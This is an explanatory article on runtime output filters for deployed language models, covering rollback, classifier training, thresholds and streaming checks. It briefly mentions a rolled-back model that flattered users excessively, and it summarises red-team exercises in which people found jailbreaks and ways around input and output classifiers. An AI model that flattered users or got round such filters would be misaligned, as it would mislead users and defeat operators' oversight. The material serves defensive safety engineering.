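# Runtime output filtering for deployed language models, and how it works with model rollback and incident response

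## What a filter, a rollback and a withdrawal each change

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting it one small piece at a time. A deployed model does this for outside users, through a chat application or an interface on which other companies build products. The operator, the company that runs the model, tests it before release and trains it to refuse some requests. Some bad output still gets through, such as working attack code or advice that hurts the person who asked for it.

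A runtime filter automatically screens prompts, responses or both while the system is in use, and it can stop a response within a fraction of a second. Correcting the model takes hours to weeks, because people first have to notice the fault and find its source. They may then roll back, returning traffic to an earlier version of the model, its instructions or its serving code, or they may withdraw the model, removing access to it without putting an earlier version in its place. Operators do this work after an incident, an event in which a deployed system causes harm, or could have, and they must respond.

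### The path of a request

Suppose a customer types a question into the chat assistant on a shop's website. The shop's software sends the model a system prompt containing the shop's standing instructions (be polite, discuss only orders, promise no refunds), followed by any earlier turns of the conversation and then the question. AWS's *Concepts*, a developer guide from Amazon's cloud-computing arm, labels each part by origin: "system" for the instructions, "user" for what the person typed, and "assistant" for what the model wrote.

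The filter first checks this input with a classifier, a model inside the filter that scores text for how likely it is to break a stated rule. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the operator configures a set of policies, such as denied topics, sensitive personal information and forbidden words, and the service evaluates the input against all of them in parallel to save time. If the input breaks one, the user gets a message that the operator wrote in advance, and the service discards the language model's work on the request.

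A request that passes then needs a server. At Microsoft, according to *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025), a gateway receives the request, a load balancer picks a healthy machine with spare capacity, and an inference engine on that machine loads and runs the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. A large operator has many such engines, and they are not all alike. Anthropic, for example, serves its Claude models on three families of chip. Its *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) also describes separate pools of servers for short and very long inputs, with "sticky" routing that tends to send a user's follow-up messages to the same server. Two people who put the same question to the same model may therefore be using different hardware and code, although Anthropic aims for neither to notice.

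The engine then computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks one at random from the more likely candidates, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Anthropic's servers pick only from the most probable tokens, taking just enough of them for their probabilities to add up to a set figure, typically 0.99 or 0.999. On Microsoft's system in the spring of 2025, the median wait for the first token was about 0.1 seconds and the median response was complete in under 0.3 seconds, though a quarter of responses took longer than about 0.9 seconds. A filter on live traffic has to work within similar times or it will keep people waiting.

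A second check is on the output. The AWS service then sends the response unchanged, masks sensitive details in it, or replaces it with a prepared message. Some operators combine both checks in a single component. *PLLuM* (2025) describes a family of Polish language models and a proxy called Guard, which handles traffic in both directions between the user and the model, so software written for the unguarded model works with the guarded one without code changes.

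If the operator keeps logs, logging comes after delivery. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, points out that a filter's records are valuable evidence of how people really use a system and how they get around its classifiers. Practice varies, however. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, the company does not store prompts or responses for content filtering on its Azure OpenAI service, and it monitors for abuse through a separate process.

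### What "the model" is made of

The system users call "the model" combines weights, instructions, serving code and filters. The operator can change any one of these without changing the others.

Only the weights require training. The instructions are plain text, which an operator can rewrite in a minute, even in the middle of a conversation. For example, Anthropic can automatically add instructions to Claude's system prompt when a classifier detects a likely attempt to generate spam or malware. Serving code includes the routing rules, the server settings and the procedure for picking tokens. In 2025, Anthropic had to correct each of these separately after all three had degraded Claude's responses. It attributed the problems to infrastructure bugs alone.

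Filters can also be changed separately from the model. *SAFESHIELD* (2026), a safety design for small language models, keeps its moderation rules in configuration files outside the model, so a deployer can revise the safeguards without retraining the model, or replace the model without reorganising the safeguards. An AWS guardrail can attach to any text or image model on the platform. AWS updates the classifiers behind its guardrails on its own schedule, with no action from the customer. A shop's assistant could therefore start refusing a question it answered the week before, even though nobody had changed the model or its instructions. AWS advises customers to keep testing.

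Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, show how much filters matter to the finished product. The two share one underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 has strong safeguards and is for general use. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

"Rollback" can therefore mean different things, since an operator can return some parts of a system to an earlier version and not others. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024. Engineers dealt with 15.2% of the severe incidents studied in depth by reverting to a previous stable version. This total comprises 8.9% in which they reverted an update to code or software libraries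 and 6.3% in which they reverted a configuration change. As the study defines them, both kinds of rollback concern the systems around the model's weights.

### The three corrections side by side

| | Runtime filter | Rollback | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Which prompts and responses get through; the model stays as it was | The version of the weights, instructions or serving code that handles requests | Whether users can reach the model at all |
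| How much traffic it affects | It checks everything, but only the exchanges on which it acts come out differently | Everything that went to the newer version, harmless requests included | Everything sent to the model, or everything from the customers who lose access |
| How quickly it takes effect | A fraction of a second per exchange once in place; a new classifier must first go through training and testing | As fast as the operator can move traffic, provided the earlier version is ready to run; slower across several cloud platforms | As soon as the operator closes access |
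| What the operator must know first | A kind of bad output that a classifier can recognise | An earlier version that is free of the fault | Only that leaving the model available is worse than removing it |
| What it leaves unfixed | The model's ability to produce the output, and whatever the filter misses | Any danger that the earlier version shares | The fault itself, and any copies outside the operator's control |

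How much an operator knows about the fault (the fourth row) usually determines which of these it can use. An operator can describe what instructions for a nerve agent look like and train a classifier on the description. Other faults, such as the excessive flattery that led OpenAI to roll back GPT-4o in April 2025, lie in tone or judgement and are hard to recognise in any single response. If an update introduced such a fault, returning to the previous version removes it without anyone having to define it. Withdrawal requires the least knowledge of the fault but disrupts users the most.

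Withdrawal also comes in degrees. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) sorts the ways of controlling a model in use into twenty mechanisms, including output filtering and an "off-switch". The off-switch ranges from limiting a customer's request rate, through suspending the customer and retiring a model version, to closing the whole platform. Anthropic's suspension of Claude Fable 5 for all users in June 2026 was toward the severe end of this range.

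All three corrections work only if the operator controls the servers. Once people have downloaded a model's weights and run them on their own machines, the original developer can't filter or redirect their traffic or cut off their access. Ansari rates both filtering and the off-switch as deployable today against ordinary users if the company running the model cooperates. Both ratings fall against an adversary who can retrain the model, and the rating for filtering falls sooner, although a filter that runs on the provider's side, outside the model, may hold up better.

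### Two kinds of filter error

A filter makes a false positive when it stops a harmless exchange and a false negative when it lets a harmful one through. Both errors happen in ordinary operation and can become incidents. In 3.8% of the severe cases that Chen and colleagues studied, the main symptom was a malfunctioning content filter, which either passed harmful content or stopped valid prompts and responses.

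Harmful exchanges are rare, so a filter wrongly stops many more harmless exchanges than it lets harmful ones through. Suppose a service handles a million exchanges a day, 100 of them harmful, and its filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly stops 0.5% of the rest. The filter lets 5 harmful exchanges through and stops about 5,000 harmless ones, so about 98% of its stops are mistakes, even though it stops only about 0.5% of all traffic. An operator can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. For cybersecurity requests to Fable 5, Anthropic deliberately accepted more false positives and set its classifiers to stop many requests it believed were probably harmless.

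### Why a filter does not repair the model

An output filter stops a response after the model has already written it. AWS, for example, charges the customer for both the model and the filter when a guardrail blocks a response, but does not charge for the model when the guardrail blocks the prompt. Blocking a response does not change the model's weights, so the same prompt may well produce the same text again.

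A filter protects users only while it is running and recognises harmful content. On Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, if the filtering system is down or cannot finish in time, the request still completes without filtering, and the customer's software can tell only by checking the response for an error message. The model itself is unchanged when this happens. It is also unchanged by a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should have stopped, so if a jailbreak gets past the filter, the model may be as capable of the harmful output as it ever was. Training the model to refuse therefore provides a second line of defence, and operators use both.

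A filter also checks only one exchange or one conversation at a time. *SAFESHIELD* processes each request independently. Other filters can check a whole conversation (AWS's checks accept a sequence of messages), but not what the same person did yesterday or from another account. Somebody can therefore split a harmful project into questions that are each harmless on their own. Catching this requires analysis across many exchanges, usually after the fact, and operators treat that as separate work from filtering. Anthropic's safeguards report of May 2025 lists real-time classifiers under one heading, and offline monitoring, threat intelligence and rapid response under others.

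### Why a rollback does not replace a filter

A rollback helps when the earlier version lacks the fault. The earlier version probably lacks a bug that arrived with last week's update, but it is likely to share a dangerous capability, since these tend to build up over several generations of models. OpenAI first treated a model as highly capable in cybersecurity in February 2026, and it has strengthened its safeguards against cyber misuse with every launch since. Rolling back its newest model by one or two versions would therefore restore a model that also needed a filter and whose filter was weaker on release.

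When researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and it wrote code to exploit a software flaw, Anthropic gave the task to a range of less capable models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. All of them could produce the same demonstration. Rolling back to any of the Claude models in that group would have taken the newer model away from users but left this output available.

### The slower loop

People have to find what a filter misses. Google's *Incident Management Guide*, by Crume, Cepoi and colleagues, recommends alerts that respond to what users experience, because alerts on a system's internal behaviour map poorly onto harm to users. Ranganathan and colleagues divide incident handling into detection, diagnosis, mitigation and a postmortem, the written account of what happened, why, and what will change. Chen and colleagues add triage, the step of assigning the incident to the right team.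 *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early framework for the most capable AI models, adds a preparation stage at the start. All four sources share the core steps of detection, diagnosis, correction and review.

Two intervals measure how fast the loop runs. Time to detect runs from the start of the harm until the operator knows of it. Time to mitigate runs from that same start until the harm stops or becomes tolerable, so it includes time to detect. O'Reilly's *Using Incident Metrics to Improve SRE at Scale*, a chapter by an engineer on Microsoft's Azure cloud, measures both from when customers first feel the effect, even if no monitor registered it. Suppose the harm begins at 9 a.m. on Monday, the operator learns of it at 9 a.m. on Tuesday, and engineers end it at 3 p.m. that day by switching to an earlier version. The time to detect is 24 hours and the time to mitigate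 is 30 hours, even if the switch itself took only a few minutes.

Most published figures are for outages. Of the severe incidents that Ranganathan and colleagues studied, a quarter took more than about 32 hours to mitigate in April 2025, and more than about 49 hours in May. About half of all the incidents in their study were timeouts, crashes and machines running out of resources, which produce error codes. Harmful or subtly wrong answers don't, and detection seems to take up most of the time. People rather than automatic monitors reported 38.3% of the generative-AI incidents in Chen and colleagues' data, compared with 13.7% for Microsoft's other cloud services, and users were often the ones who reported invalid output. The Azure chapter adds that outages took ten times as long to detect when customers found them before the monitors did.

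In *Incident Metrics in SRE*, Davidovič used simulations at Google to show that mean time to mitigate is a poor guide to whether an operator is improving. GitLab's *Incident Metrics* counts an incident as mitigated once the severe effects have ended, even if the system is still degraded, and as recovered only when the system runs normally again. By that definition, a new filter rule can mitigate an incident before anyone has repaired the model.

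## Writing the filter's rules, training it and setting its threshold

How quickly an operator can add a rule to a filter depends on the filter's design. Many classifiers learn their rules from labelled examples, so adding a rule requires new examples and retraining. Others receive the rules as text with each exchange, so the operator can change them by editing a document. In both cases, someone must first write down what the filter should block and what it should allow.

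### Rules for what to stop and what to allow

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole process at Anthropic, from the rules to the tests. The process starts with a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language that sorts content into restricted and permitted classes. For example, the rules permit recipes for mustard and forbid recipes for mustard gas (Anthropic, 2025, a shorter account of the same work, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers*).

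Their constitution for chemical weapons restricts conversations about acquiring, producing, formulating or delivering the most tightly controlled chemicals, and about getting around the checks that suppliers and governments make. The permitted part is far longer and includes ordinary chemistry, such as the uses of common medicines, and everyday requests unrelated to chemistry. It also includes harmful requests outside chemistry, such as how to make a fake ID. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to help with those either, but this classifier covers only chemical weapons, so other safeguards have to deal with them.

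Sharma and colleagues found that a clear and thorough permitted list reduces false positives. A classifier trained only on weapons questions and small talk could easily learn to treat any mention of a reagent as suspicious, but examples of harmless chemistry help it learn a narrower boundary. Sharma and colleagues also advise operators to revise the constitution regularly as tests expose weaknesses.

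### Turning the rules into training examples

Genuine requests for help with a chemical weapon are probably too rare to supply thousands of training examples, so Sharma and colleagues have language models write the examples. A "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse, writes requests that cover every class in the constitution, then writes both harmful and harmless responses to them. Another model removes any refusals, because a refusal labeled "harmful" would teach the classifier to treat refusals as harmful.

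The next step is augmentation, which makes new versions of each example with the same meaning and label. Language models translate the examples, paraphrase them, attach different system prompts and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes combining several of these changes. Without this step, a classifier trained on plain English requests might miss the same requests in Swahili.

The team also gives a model descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and has it invent new attacks, some of them spread over several turns of conversation. They recommend checking that each invented attack gets a harmful answer out of a helpful-only model, since poor attacks can make the classifier worse. They then add a large pool of harmless requests, which Anthropic obtained from contractors and not from its customers' conversations.

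At a fixed false-positive rate, the classifiers generally caught more jailbreaks when Anthropic used a larger model, more training examples or more kinds of augmentation.

### Training and testing the classifiers

Anthropic made the classifiers by fine-tuning existing Claude models, or training them further, on the new examples. The input classifier receives a template that describes the task and contains the whole prompt, and the model's next token serves as the verdict. The output classifier gives a score after every token, so the system can stop a response partway through.

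Anthropic tested two versions, and its best-known figures come from different versions. The prototype guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets detailed answers to nearly every question in a domain. About 183 took an active part, and Anthropic estimates that they spent more than 3,000 hours on it. None of their 113 reports showed answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, which made it unusable as a product.

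The later version covered only chemical weapons. Anthropic built it on a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, lengthened the permitted list and recalibrated the thresholds. It then tested 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks, of which 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. On 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which Anthropic notes was not statistically significant at that sample size. They increased the compute needed for a response by 23.7%.

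Those results come from automated tests, and human attackers did better. In February 2025, Anthropic put a demonstration of the technique online for a week, again on chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours on it in total. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people then did, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. The demonstration was easier to beat than a live product, because participants got automatic feedback on whether each answer was good enough and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.

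The 0.38-point figure also depends on how narrow the rules were. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's constitution, which also covers biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the false-positive rate on Claude.ai was about 1.74%. An operator that adds subjects to its restricted list should expect to stop more harmless requests.

Later systems improve on both versions. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one that flags 0.05% of production traffic and uses far less compute.

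### Filters that read the rules each time

Anthropic's classifiers learn only from examples that other models wrote using the constitution, and the constitution itself is never part of their input when they run. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) similarly describes most classifiers as inferring a policy from thousands of labelled samples and needing retraining when the policy changes.

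The gpt-oss-safeguard models, whose weights OpenAI released in October 2025, take a written policy and the content to judge. The model reasons about how the policy applies, in text that the operator can inspect, and then gives a verdict. OpenAI developed the approach for an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, whose policies it can update in production faster than it could retrain a classifier. When OpenAI launches a new model, it often starts with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns the real risks. Safety reasoning can use a lot of computing power, as much as 16% of the total in some launches.

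Ready-made filters of both designs are now available. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) lists Llama Guard, ShieldGemma, WildGuard, Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard among the guard models that work from fixed categories. Those that accept a policy from the operator include gpt-oss-safeguard, DynaGuard, FlexGuard and ShieldLM. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes another configurable model, which answers "safe" or "unsafe" and uses the probability of the first token in its answer as a confidence score. An operator can apply a threshold to that score, as with an ordinary classifier.

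Editing a policy can be very fast. Willner (2026), in *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale*, reports spending about an hour building a filter that catches requests to undress real people in photographs. He spent half of that time on a first draft and half on refining how it handled difficult cases. The filter runs on CoPE, an open model that reads the policy each time it classifies something, which takes under 0.2 seconds on a single consumer graphics card. Willner says relabelling data for a traditional classifier used to take weeks or even months. He co-founded the company that develops CoPE. He had tested the new filter only on the examples he used to build it, so he expects it to be somewhat less accurate on others.

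OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) measures how reliably these models follow several policies at once, counting an answer as correct only if it is right under every policy. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3% and Safety Reasoner 52.2%. The report adds that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better. Sharma and colleagues similarly found that their trained classifiers blocked more jailbreaks, refused fewer harmless requests and cost less to run than Claude 3.5 Sonnet working from a prompt.

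Models find rules with exceptions particularly hard to apply. Zhang and colleagues gave models 1,000 conversations, each with policies at different levels of difficulty, and asked which rules each conversation broke. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model found exactly the right set in 38.6% of cases when the rules were independent, but only 2.0% when some rules could waive or tighten others. GPT-5.5, a much more capable general model, fell from 54.0% to 35.3%. This is a severe test, since a typical conversation broke about six rules and a filter may need to know only whether it broke any. Asking about one rule at a time and supplying only the relevant context raised gpt-oss-safeguard's score from 2.0% to 42.3% on the policies with exceptions, but required many more calls to the model.

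A policy-reading model may also fail to adjust its verdicts when the operator changes the policy. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) took conversations that broke a rule, deleted that rule from the policy and asked for a new verdict, which should have been "safe". DynaGuard-8B, a specialised guard model, gave that answer in 36% of cases, while the small general model Qwen3-4B gave it in 64%, or 82% when allowed to reason first. Shuffling the order of the rules also lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from about 82% to 74%. These models had probably learned a general sense of what is unsafe and relied on it more than on the policy text. Reasoning reduces the problem but is slow, so Li and colleagues trained a guard model that compresses its reasoning into ten internal steps, which made it about 11 times faster than the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B.

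### How fast a filter can change during an incident

An operator with a policy-reading filter can write a new rule in about an hour. Testing it should take longer, because an edited policy may not change the verdicts as intended and may interfere with rules that used to work. A sensible minimum is to rerun a fixed set of harmful and harmless exchanges after every edit, including some that the new rule should not affect.

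Retraining takes longer. After researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier against their technique and announced it on June 30, 18 days after suspending the model. The classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests in routine coding and debugging. A hurried fix for one technique can therefore add false positives that the operator has to reduce later.

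An operator whose filter has no written policy to edit can still lower the threshold of its existing classifier in minutes. But this raises false positives on everything the classifier covers, and it does little against an attack that the classifier scores as almost certainly harmless. An operator with both designs could deploy a written rule first and train a dedicated classifier while that rule is in use.

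### Checking the input, the output or the whole exchange

An input classifier receives only the prompt, so it has to predict what the model will write. An output classifier receives the response without the prompt. It can catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking question, but it cannot use the question as context. An exchange classifier evaluates the prompt and response together.

Adding input and output classifiers clearly reduces harmful answers. Sharma and colleagues tested this on a sample of the prompts people had used to attack their prototype. Claude with only its refusal training gave a harmful answer to about 14% of them. An input classifier reduced this to 2%, and input and output classifiers together reduced it to 0.5%.

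Even so, judging each side separately left gaps, because text that looks harmless on its own can mean something else in context. In further tests, Anthropic found ways to exploit these gaps. Evading the filters often made the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one method and 49% with another. The drop varied a good deal, and Cunningham and colleagues concluded that attackers could probably find methods that reduce accuracy less.

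They therefore compared two designs. The older one had an input classifier built on Claude Haiku 3.5 and a smaller output classifier. The newer one used a single exchange classifier, also built on Haiku 3.5, which checked the prompt and then checked the response in context as the model wrote it. The team built it without special training, by giving their existing input classifier the response as well as the prompt. They set both systems to refuse 0.1% of conversations in the same public collection, then paid people to attack them with eight questions about weapons. A "high-risk vulnerability" was an attack that got answers to more than five of the eight, each at least half as detailed as those of an unguarded model.

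| | Separate input and output classifiers | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Attack queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Attacks that answered all eight questions at half detail | 4 | 1 |
| Time to find them, by the attackers' own reports | 27 hours on average | 100 hours |
| Relative computing cost of the filter | 100% | 150% |

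The exchange classifier had less than half the vulnerability rate of the older design. But it had only two vulnerabilities, and if the systems had been equally weak, chance alone would have given it two or fewer of the 15 about a quarter of the time. The systems also guarded different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the older design and Claude Opus 4 for the newer one, though the researchers doubt that this made much difference. The longer search for a complete attack also suggests that the exchange classifier is stronger, as does the reasoning behind its design, since it has strictly more information to work with.

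The filter uses extra compute because a larger model now reads every response. Anthropic later removed most of this overhead by first screening all traffic with a classifier that uses very little compute.

### Choosing the threshold

The operator has to decide how high a classifier's score must be before the filter acts. A common method starts from the share of harmless conversations the operator is willing to flag by mistake. To calibrate a classifier to a 0.1% flag rate, the operator scores a large sample of harmless conversations and sets the threshold so that only one in a thousand scores above it. Cunningham and colleagues did this with WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, before measuring how many attacks each system caught. Fixing the flag rate first makes the comparison fair, because any classifier can catch more attacks by stopping more conversations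 of every kind.

With two classifiers, the operator has two thresholds to set. Sharma and colleagues tried a range of combinations and chose the one that caught the most jailbreaks while staying within three limits on harmless material. The system could stop at most 5% of WildChat's single questions. It could also stop at most 0.5% more of WildChat's longer conversations, and at most 5% more of OR-Bench's prompts, than the unguarded model refused. OR-Bench is a set of harmless prompts designed to test for needless refusals. A limit on it matters because most ordinary chat is nowhere near the boundary between harmless and harmful, so a classifier can do very well on ordinary chat and still block chemists' legitimate questions.

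A flag rate holds only for the kind of conversation in the sample. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tested this with 10,000 opening messages from WildChat. Thresholds that flagged 1% of those messages flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of the messages in LMSYS-Chat-1M, another large collection of real chats.

Curated prompts can be worse than real users' prompts for setting a threshold. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) examines detectors that look for jailbreaks in a model's internal activity. Their thresholds were set on curated harmless prompts to give 5% false positives. On real users' prompts, the rate was higher than 5% in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model. A threshold set on the same number of real users' prompts gave fewer false positives, so the curated set's small size was not the cause.

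A classifier can also refuse less traffic in production than it did when its threshold was set. The two systems that Cunningham and colleagues set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat refused 0.073% and 0.038% of Anthropic's production traffic, with the exchange classifier at the lower rate. An operator can measure the production rate in advance by running a new classifier on live traffic without letting it block anything. Harmful exchanges in that traffic are usually too rare to distort the result.

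Chance adds a further error when the sample is small. Ten thousand harmless conversations contain only about ten above a 0.1% threshold, and another ten thousand might easily contain six or fourteen. A statistical method called conformal calibration allows for this. In its standard form, the operator sorts the scores of *n* harmless examples from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at the score in position (*n* + 1)(1 − *a*), rounded up, where *a* is the highest acceptable false-positive rate. The probability that a new harmless example scores above the threshold is then at most *a*, averaged over the samples the operator might have drawn. A limit of 0.1% requires at least 999 examples.

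*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) applied conformal calibration to classifiers for phishing emails. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the classifier, false positives fell from 4.0% to 0.8%, but the share of phishing emails it caught also fell, from 93.8% to 87.5%. Conformal calibration's guarantee holds only if future traffic resembles the calibration sample, so the method does not correct the mismatch between curated prompts and real ones.

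### What a single flag proves

When harm is rare, most of a filter's stops are mistakes, even at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a day and 10 of them are harmful. A filter that catches 95% of harmful exchanges stops 9 or 10 of them. If it also stops 0.1% of harmless exchanges, it makes about 10,000 wrong stops, so only about one stop in 1,050 is correct.

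The general formula is short. Let *p* be the share of exchanges that are harmful, *c* the share of those that the filter catches, and *f* the share of harmless exchanges that it wrongly stops. The share of stops that are correct is then

*pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

In the example, *p* is one in a million, so the term with *f* is far larger than the rest. Raising the catch rate to 100% would add half a correct stop a day. For half of all stops to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in a million, a thousand times lower than in the example.

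This depends heavily on how common the harm is. If 2% of emails were phishing, the phishing classifier that Bista and colleagues calibrated would correctly stop 175 of every 10,000 emails and wrongly stop about 78. Roughly seven in ten of its stops would be right, even though its false-positive rate is eight times that of the filter in the example.

An operator that suspended accounts on a single flag would therefore suspend up to 10,000 innocent people a day to catch nine or ten others. People who have one answer blocked can rephrase the question or look elsewhere, but if they lose their account they may also lose their work. Having staff read every flagged exchange first would be fairer, but at two minutes each it would take more than 330 hours a day, or over 40 full-time reviewers.

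Repeated flags are better evidence than a single flag, but false positives tend to fall on the same users. Suppose the 10 million exchanges come from 500,000 people who send 20 each. If false positives fell at random, only about 94 harmless users would get two or more flags in a day. A toxicologist, for example, asks about poisons all day, and whatever misled the classifier in her first question is probably in the next one too. A run of flags can result from a user's profession as easily as from bad intent, so it is reason to examine the account more closely but not enough to close it. After its 2025 demonstration, Anthropic proposed using repeated flags to find users worth investigating and weaknesses in the classifiers.

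### The safety margin

An operator may block some requests that are probably harmless in order to miss fewer harmful ones, as Anthropic did in cybersecurity with Fable 5. These probably harmless requests form the safety margin. A request passes only if it looks clearly safe.

A margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. A jailbreak that gets a request only slightly past the classifier is likely to produce material from the margin, which was probably harmless. An attacker needs a much stronger jailbreak to reach the content the operator is worried about. Anthropic classed the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June 2026 as minor for this reason.

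Fable 5's biology safeguards are the clearest published case of a very large margin. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the model could outperform experts on some complex biological tasks and could significantly help someone develop a weapon. Harmful and legitimate biology requests are also hard to tell apart. Making a live vaccine involves growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of research on snake venom. Anthropic did not yet have a classifier that could reliably distinguish harmful requests from legitimate ones, so at launch it blocked Fable 5 from answering almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model.

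The operator expected the broad filter to annoy biologists and anyone with a question about a blood test, but the alternative was to withhold the model from everybody for weeks or months while work on the classifier continued. A broad filter that errs in one subject affects only the users interested in that subject, and others, such as coders and lawyers, can use the model immediately. This reasoning seems sound as long as the operator later narrows the filter.

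Anthropic updated its biology classifier on August 7, 2026. Over several weeks, its staff rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe permitted uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. They then generated new training data from the revised constitution and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own tests, the update cut the number of biology requests diverted to the weaker model by about 85%. Most questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology should now reach Fable 5. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so professional researchers gained little from the change.

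The 85% figure measures how much less the filter interferes, not how many harmful requests get through. Switching the filter off would score 100%. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful content and on research that could be used for good or harm. To judge whether the classifier had become more accurate or only more lenient, an outsider would need the share of harmful requests caught before and after the update.

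An operator can reduce false positives in three ways. It can raise the threshold, which also lets more harmful requests through. It can improve the classifier so that it better separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Or it can change the rules to permit requests that the filter used to block on purpose. Anthropic's biology update combined better training with more detailed rules. In cybersecurity, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives for the successor model released in September 2026, and attributes part of the drop to a new rule that allows users to search for software vulnerabilities but not to write code that exploits them.

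Fable 5.1 also has a wide safety margin in cybersecurity, which Anthropic justifies by the model's greater capabilities. Its filters stop fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch but are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5, a less capable model. Better classifiers therefore do not necessarily narrow the margin, because a miss does more harm when the model is more capable.

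## Screening a response while it is being generated

Chat applications usually stream their responses, sending text to the user as the model generates it. At 50 tokens a second, a 500-token answer takes ten seconds to finish, and most people would rather start reading straight away. Streaming makes an output filter harder to design, because a filter that waits for the finished response runs after the user has already read it, and one that runs earlier has to score a fragment without the rest of the text.

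A classifier that sees only fragments of a response can block harmless text or miss harmful text. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *FreoStream* that a filter may cut a response off at the word "overdose" even when the passage is about preventing overdoses. In a response to a jailbreak, each fragment may look harmless even though the response as a whole is harmful.

In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well ordinary guard models handle incomplete responses. They showed each model a response one sentence at a time and counted a false alarm if the model flagged a safe response at any point. On StreamSafe, their own test set, LlamaGuard3-8B raised false alarms on 59% of safe responses, and WildGuard-7B and Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen each did so on about 45%. All three models classified the same test set well when given complete responses.

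Checking a response repeatedly as it is generated makes a false alarm more likely. A response of 16 sentences gets 16 checks, and one false alarm is enough to stop it. If each check wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless fragments, and the errors were independent, the filter would stop 1 − 0.995¹⁶, or about 7.7%, of harmless responses of that length. The true figure would be lower, because successive checks read mostly the same text and their errors overlap. But an operator who sets the threshold from single checks will still stop more responses than intended. To avoid this, the operator has to set the threshold using a sample of whole responses, counting each as flagged if any of its checks exceeds the threshold.

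### Checking by token, sentence or chunk

A filter reacts fastest if it produces a new score after every token, as Anthropic's 2025 output classifier does. Sharma and colleagues trained that classifier to predict, from the text so far, whether the complete response will be harmful. It reuses its earlier computations, so each new token adds little work. Without this reuse, a separate guard model has to run again for every token, which takes a lot of compute even though one more token rarely changes the meaning of a passage.

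Sentences are a natural alternative because each usually expresses a complete thought. Yu and colleagues' guard waits for punctuation, then scores the user's question together with the response so far. To teach the guard to recognize when harm begins, they cut responses off at various points and labelled each partial response, with extra examples from around the first harmful sentence. On WildGuardTest, a public test set, a version trained only on complete responses caught 61% of harmful responses within two sentences. Adding the partial responses to the training data raised this to 89%.

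Fixed chunks of, say, 50 tokens make the amount of computation and the delay predictable. They also suit source code and tables, where punctuation is a poor guide to meaning. But a chunk can end in the middle of a sentence, such as after "You could mix bleach with ammonia" and before "but this releases a toxic gas, so never do it". Scoring all the text so far, instead of only the newest chunk, lets the classifier see the beginning of a split sentence, but not an end that hasn't arrived yet.

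### Holding text back or releasing it first

The operator also has to decide what the user sees while a check is running. The filter can hold each chunk back until it passes, or the application can show the text immediately and cut the response off if a check fails.

Suppose the model writes 50 tokens a second, the filter checks text in chunks of 50 tokens, and each check takes 0.2 seconds. If the filter holds text back until it has been checked, the user waits 1.2 seconds for the first words, one second for the model to write the chunk and 0.2 seconds for the check. If the application releases text first, the user sees words almost at once. But if harmful text starts at the beginning of a chunk, the user can read about 60 tokens of it, the 50 in the chunk and the ten that the model writes during the check. The user can read more if the first check misses the harmful text.

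If the model writes *v* tokens per second and the filter takes *d* seconds to check each chunk of *n* tokens, holding text back until it passes delays the first text by *n*/*v* + *d* seconds. Releasing text before checking it exposes up to *n* + *vd* tokens, the number the model writes in that time. The table applies these formulas to a 500-token response.

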